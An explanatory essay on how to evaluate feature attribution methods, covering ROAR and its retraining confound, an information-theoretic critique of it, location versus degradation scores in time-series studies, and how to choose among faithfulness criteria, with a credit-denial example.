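The new network was trained on images with the average colour in place of the removed pixels, so it should fail only if the remaining pixels don't contain enough information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each setting. Their controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter.

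Under the random ranking, retraining made a large difference to accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks still reached 63.53%.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every share of pixels removed. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods lifted them slightly above random, so part of their failure may come from ranking strongly negative scores as unimportant.

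The retrained network may rely on other pixels, so an attribution that fails ROAR may still carry information about the original network.

An artificial example in the paper shows the difference, though Hooker and colleagues interpret it differently. They generated 16 features that shared a common source of noise, but only four were related to the label. They then removed the 12 unrelated features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. The trained linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the related features. They take the quick drop as proof that a test without retraining can reward a completely wrong ranking.

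But the trained model does depend on the unrelated features, because it uses them to cancel the shared noise. For example, suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second from the first, so removing the second feature ruins the prediction even though that feature is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the 16-feature example, a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four related features, so ROAR doesn't detect the original model's dependence on the other 12.

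### The data-processing objection

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution can get a better ROAR score while carrying less information about the model. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It says that processing a message cannot add information about its source unless the processing has some other access to that source. The argument has five steps:

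1. For a known input, the attribution's information about the model is $I(F; A \mid X)$. (The paper also counts information about which attribution method produced it.)
2. Blur the attribution with a fixed filter to get a new one, $\tilde{A}$. The filter has no access to the model, so anything $\tilde{A}$ reveals about the model was already in $A$, and $I(F; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(F; A \mid X)$.
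3. ROAR uses the attribution only to decide which pixels to remove. For a known input, the altered image therefore can't reveal more about the model than $\tilde{A}$ does.
4. The retrained network's accuracy depends on how much the altered images reveal about the *label*, which is a different quantity. It can fall even when the information about the model falls.
5. If blurring improves a ROAR score, the improvement can't come from added information about the model.

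A two-pixel example proves that this can happen. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Depending on the model, the attribution ranks the first pixel higher in half of the cases and the second in the other half. If ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel, a retrained network can reach an accuracy of 75%. Replacing both scores with their sum and subtracting a tiny amount from the second gives the same result for every model, so the new attribution carries no information. But ROAR now always removes the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%. Since lower accuracy counts as better, the uninformative attribution gets the better score.

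Song and colleagues then tried two simple filters on three image datasets. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each pixel's importance score with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. The filters had a similar effect on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce such distortions. The results probably improved because blurring groups the pixels marked for removal together. When the team removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the model, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the removed pixels were scattered but only 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

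The experiments prove a little less than the two-pixel example does. The inequality in step 2 allows equality, and a Gaussian blur can in principle be largely undone, so the blurred attributions may have lost hardly any information. Blurring may also average out random errors in a noisy attribution, which would improve the pixel ranking without adding information. Part of the improvement in score after blurring would then reflect a better ranking.

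All these experiments involve retraining, but steps 2 and 3 of the argument also apply to the change test, which likewise uses the attribution only to choose points. A tester can check for the problem by smoothing an attribution along the time axis and repeating the test. If smoothing increases the damage, the tester should next compare the smoothed attribution with random blocks of the same lengths as its marks.

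### True locations and change scores

Attributions can also be tested against the true location of the evidence, which is useful if beating random doesn't always show that an attribution carries information. Baer and colleagues used both kinds of test in their 2025 study of artificial series. They planted one of four shapes (a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) in each series. In four datasets, the shape was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They calculated each attribution's degradation score and measured how well its highest-scored points matched the planted shape, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

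The two measures often contradicted each other. Location scores were higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while degradation scores were higher for class 0 in six. The average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class, so a well-placed attribution was hardly more likely than a badly placed one to score well on degradation.

These are the scores for Occlusion on the dataset with sine waves of different heights:

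| Network | Measure | Class 0 (low wave) | Class 1 (high wave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| ResNet | Degradation, zero | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| ResNet | Degradation, noise | 0.334 | 0.229 |
| InceptionTime | Location | 0.219 | 0.681 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, zero | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation, noise | 0.261 | 0.434 |

One interpretation is that the change test is misleading. Altered series are unlike the training data, and a network may tend to predict one class whenever it receives such a series. The difference between the classes would then come from the alteration, not the attributions.

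Alternatively, the change test may correctly measure which points the network relies on, and those points may cover only part of the planted shape. For example, a network could detect a raised level using only the jumps at its two ends. An attribution that marked just the jumps would correctly show what the network uses but score poorly on location. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their location measure.

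The table slightly supports the second reading. Both networks were tested with the same planted waves and replacement values, yet the two measures give conflicting results for ResNet and consistent results for InceptionTime, though only narrowly when the replacement values are zeros. The difference must therefore come partly from the networks. They may rely on different points, but they may also react differently to unrealistic series, and the study has no independent record of which points they used. The location score is no better as a measure of information about the model, since a rule that found the planted shapes without using either network would score well.

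### Choosing between criteria

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect measures of faithfulness to conflict. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of scores doesn't make clear how to interpret it. Each measure supplies its own interpretation through which altered inputs it uses, which response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results.

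Suppose a time series has two redundant stretches, either of which is enough for a classifier to give the same output, and an explanation marks only the first. Removing that stretch leaves the output unchanged, so the explanation fails a removal test. Keeping only that stretch also leaves the output unchanged, so the explanation passes a retention test. Both results are correct because the stretch is sufficient for the output but not necessary.

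Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the reference according to what the explanation is meant to explain, which rules govern it and what purpose it serves. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Because the notice should tell people where they fell short, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold over an outstanding one.

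Knowing what an explanation will be used for does not always determine how to rank the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 but have no effect separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and credit checks. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone avoids this problem but fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight. The paper leaves open which ranking to use.

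A cardiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on the QRS spike needs a removal test with a medically plausible replacement. An engineer who wants to store only a tenth of each recording needs a retention test. Both should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

None of the eight criteria analysed in the paper depends on how the explanation was produced. A rule that marks the highest points without using the model counts as faithful under a removal test if the classifier relies on peaks. That may be enough for someone who only needs a correct account of this classifier, but anyone who expects the attribution method to detect when the next classifier relies on something else also needs the comparison with model-free rules.
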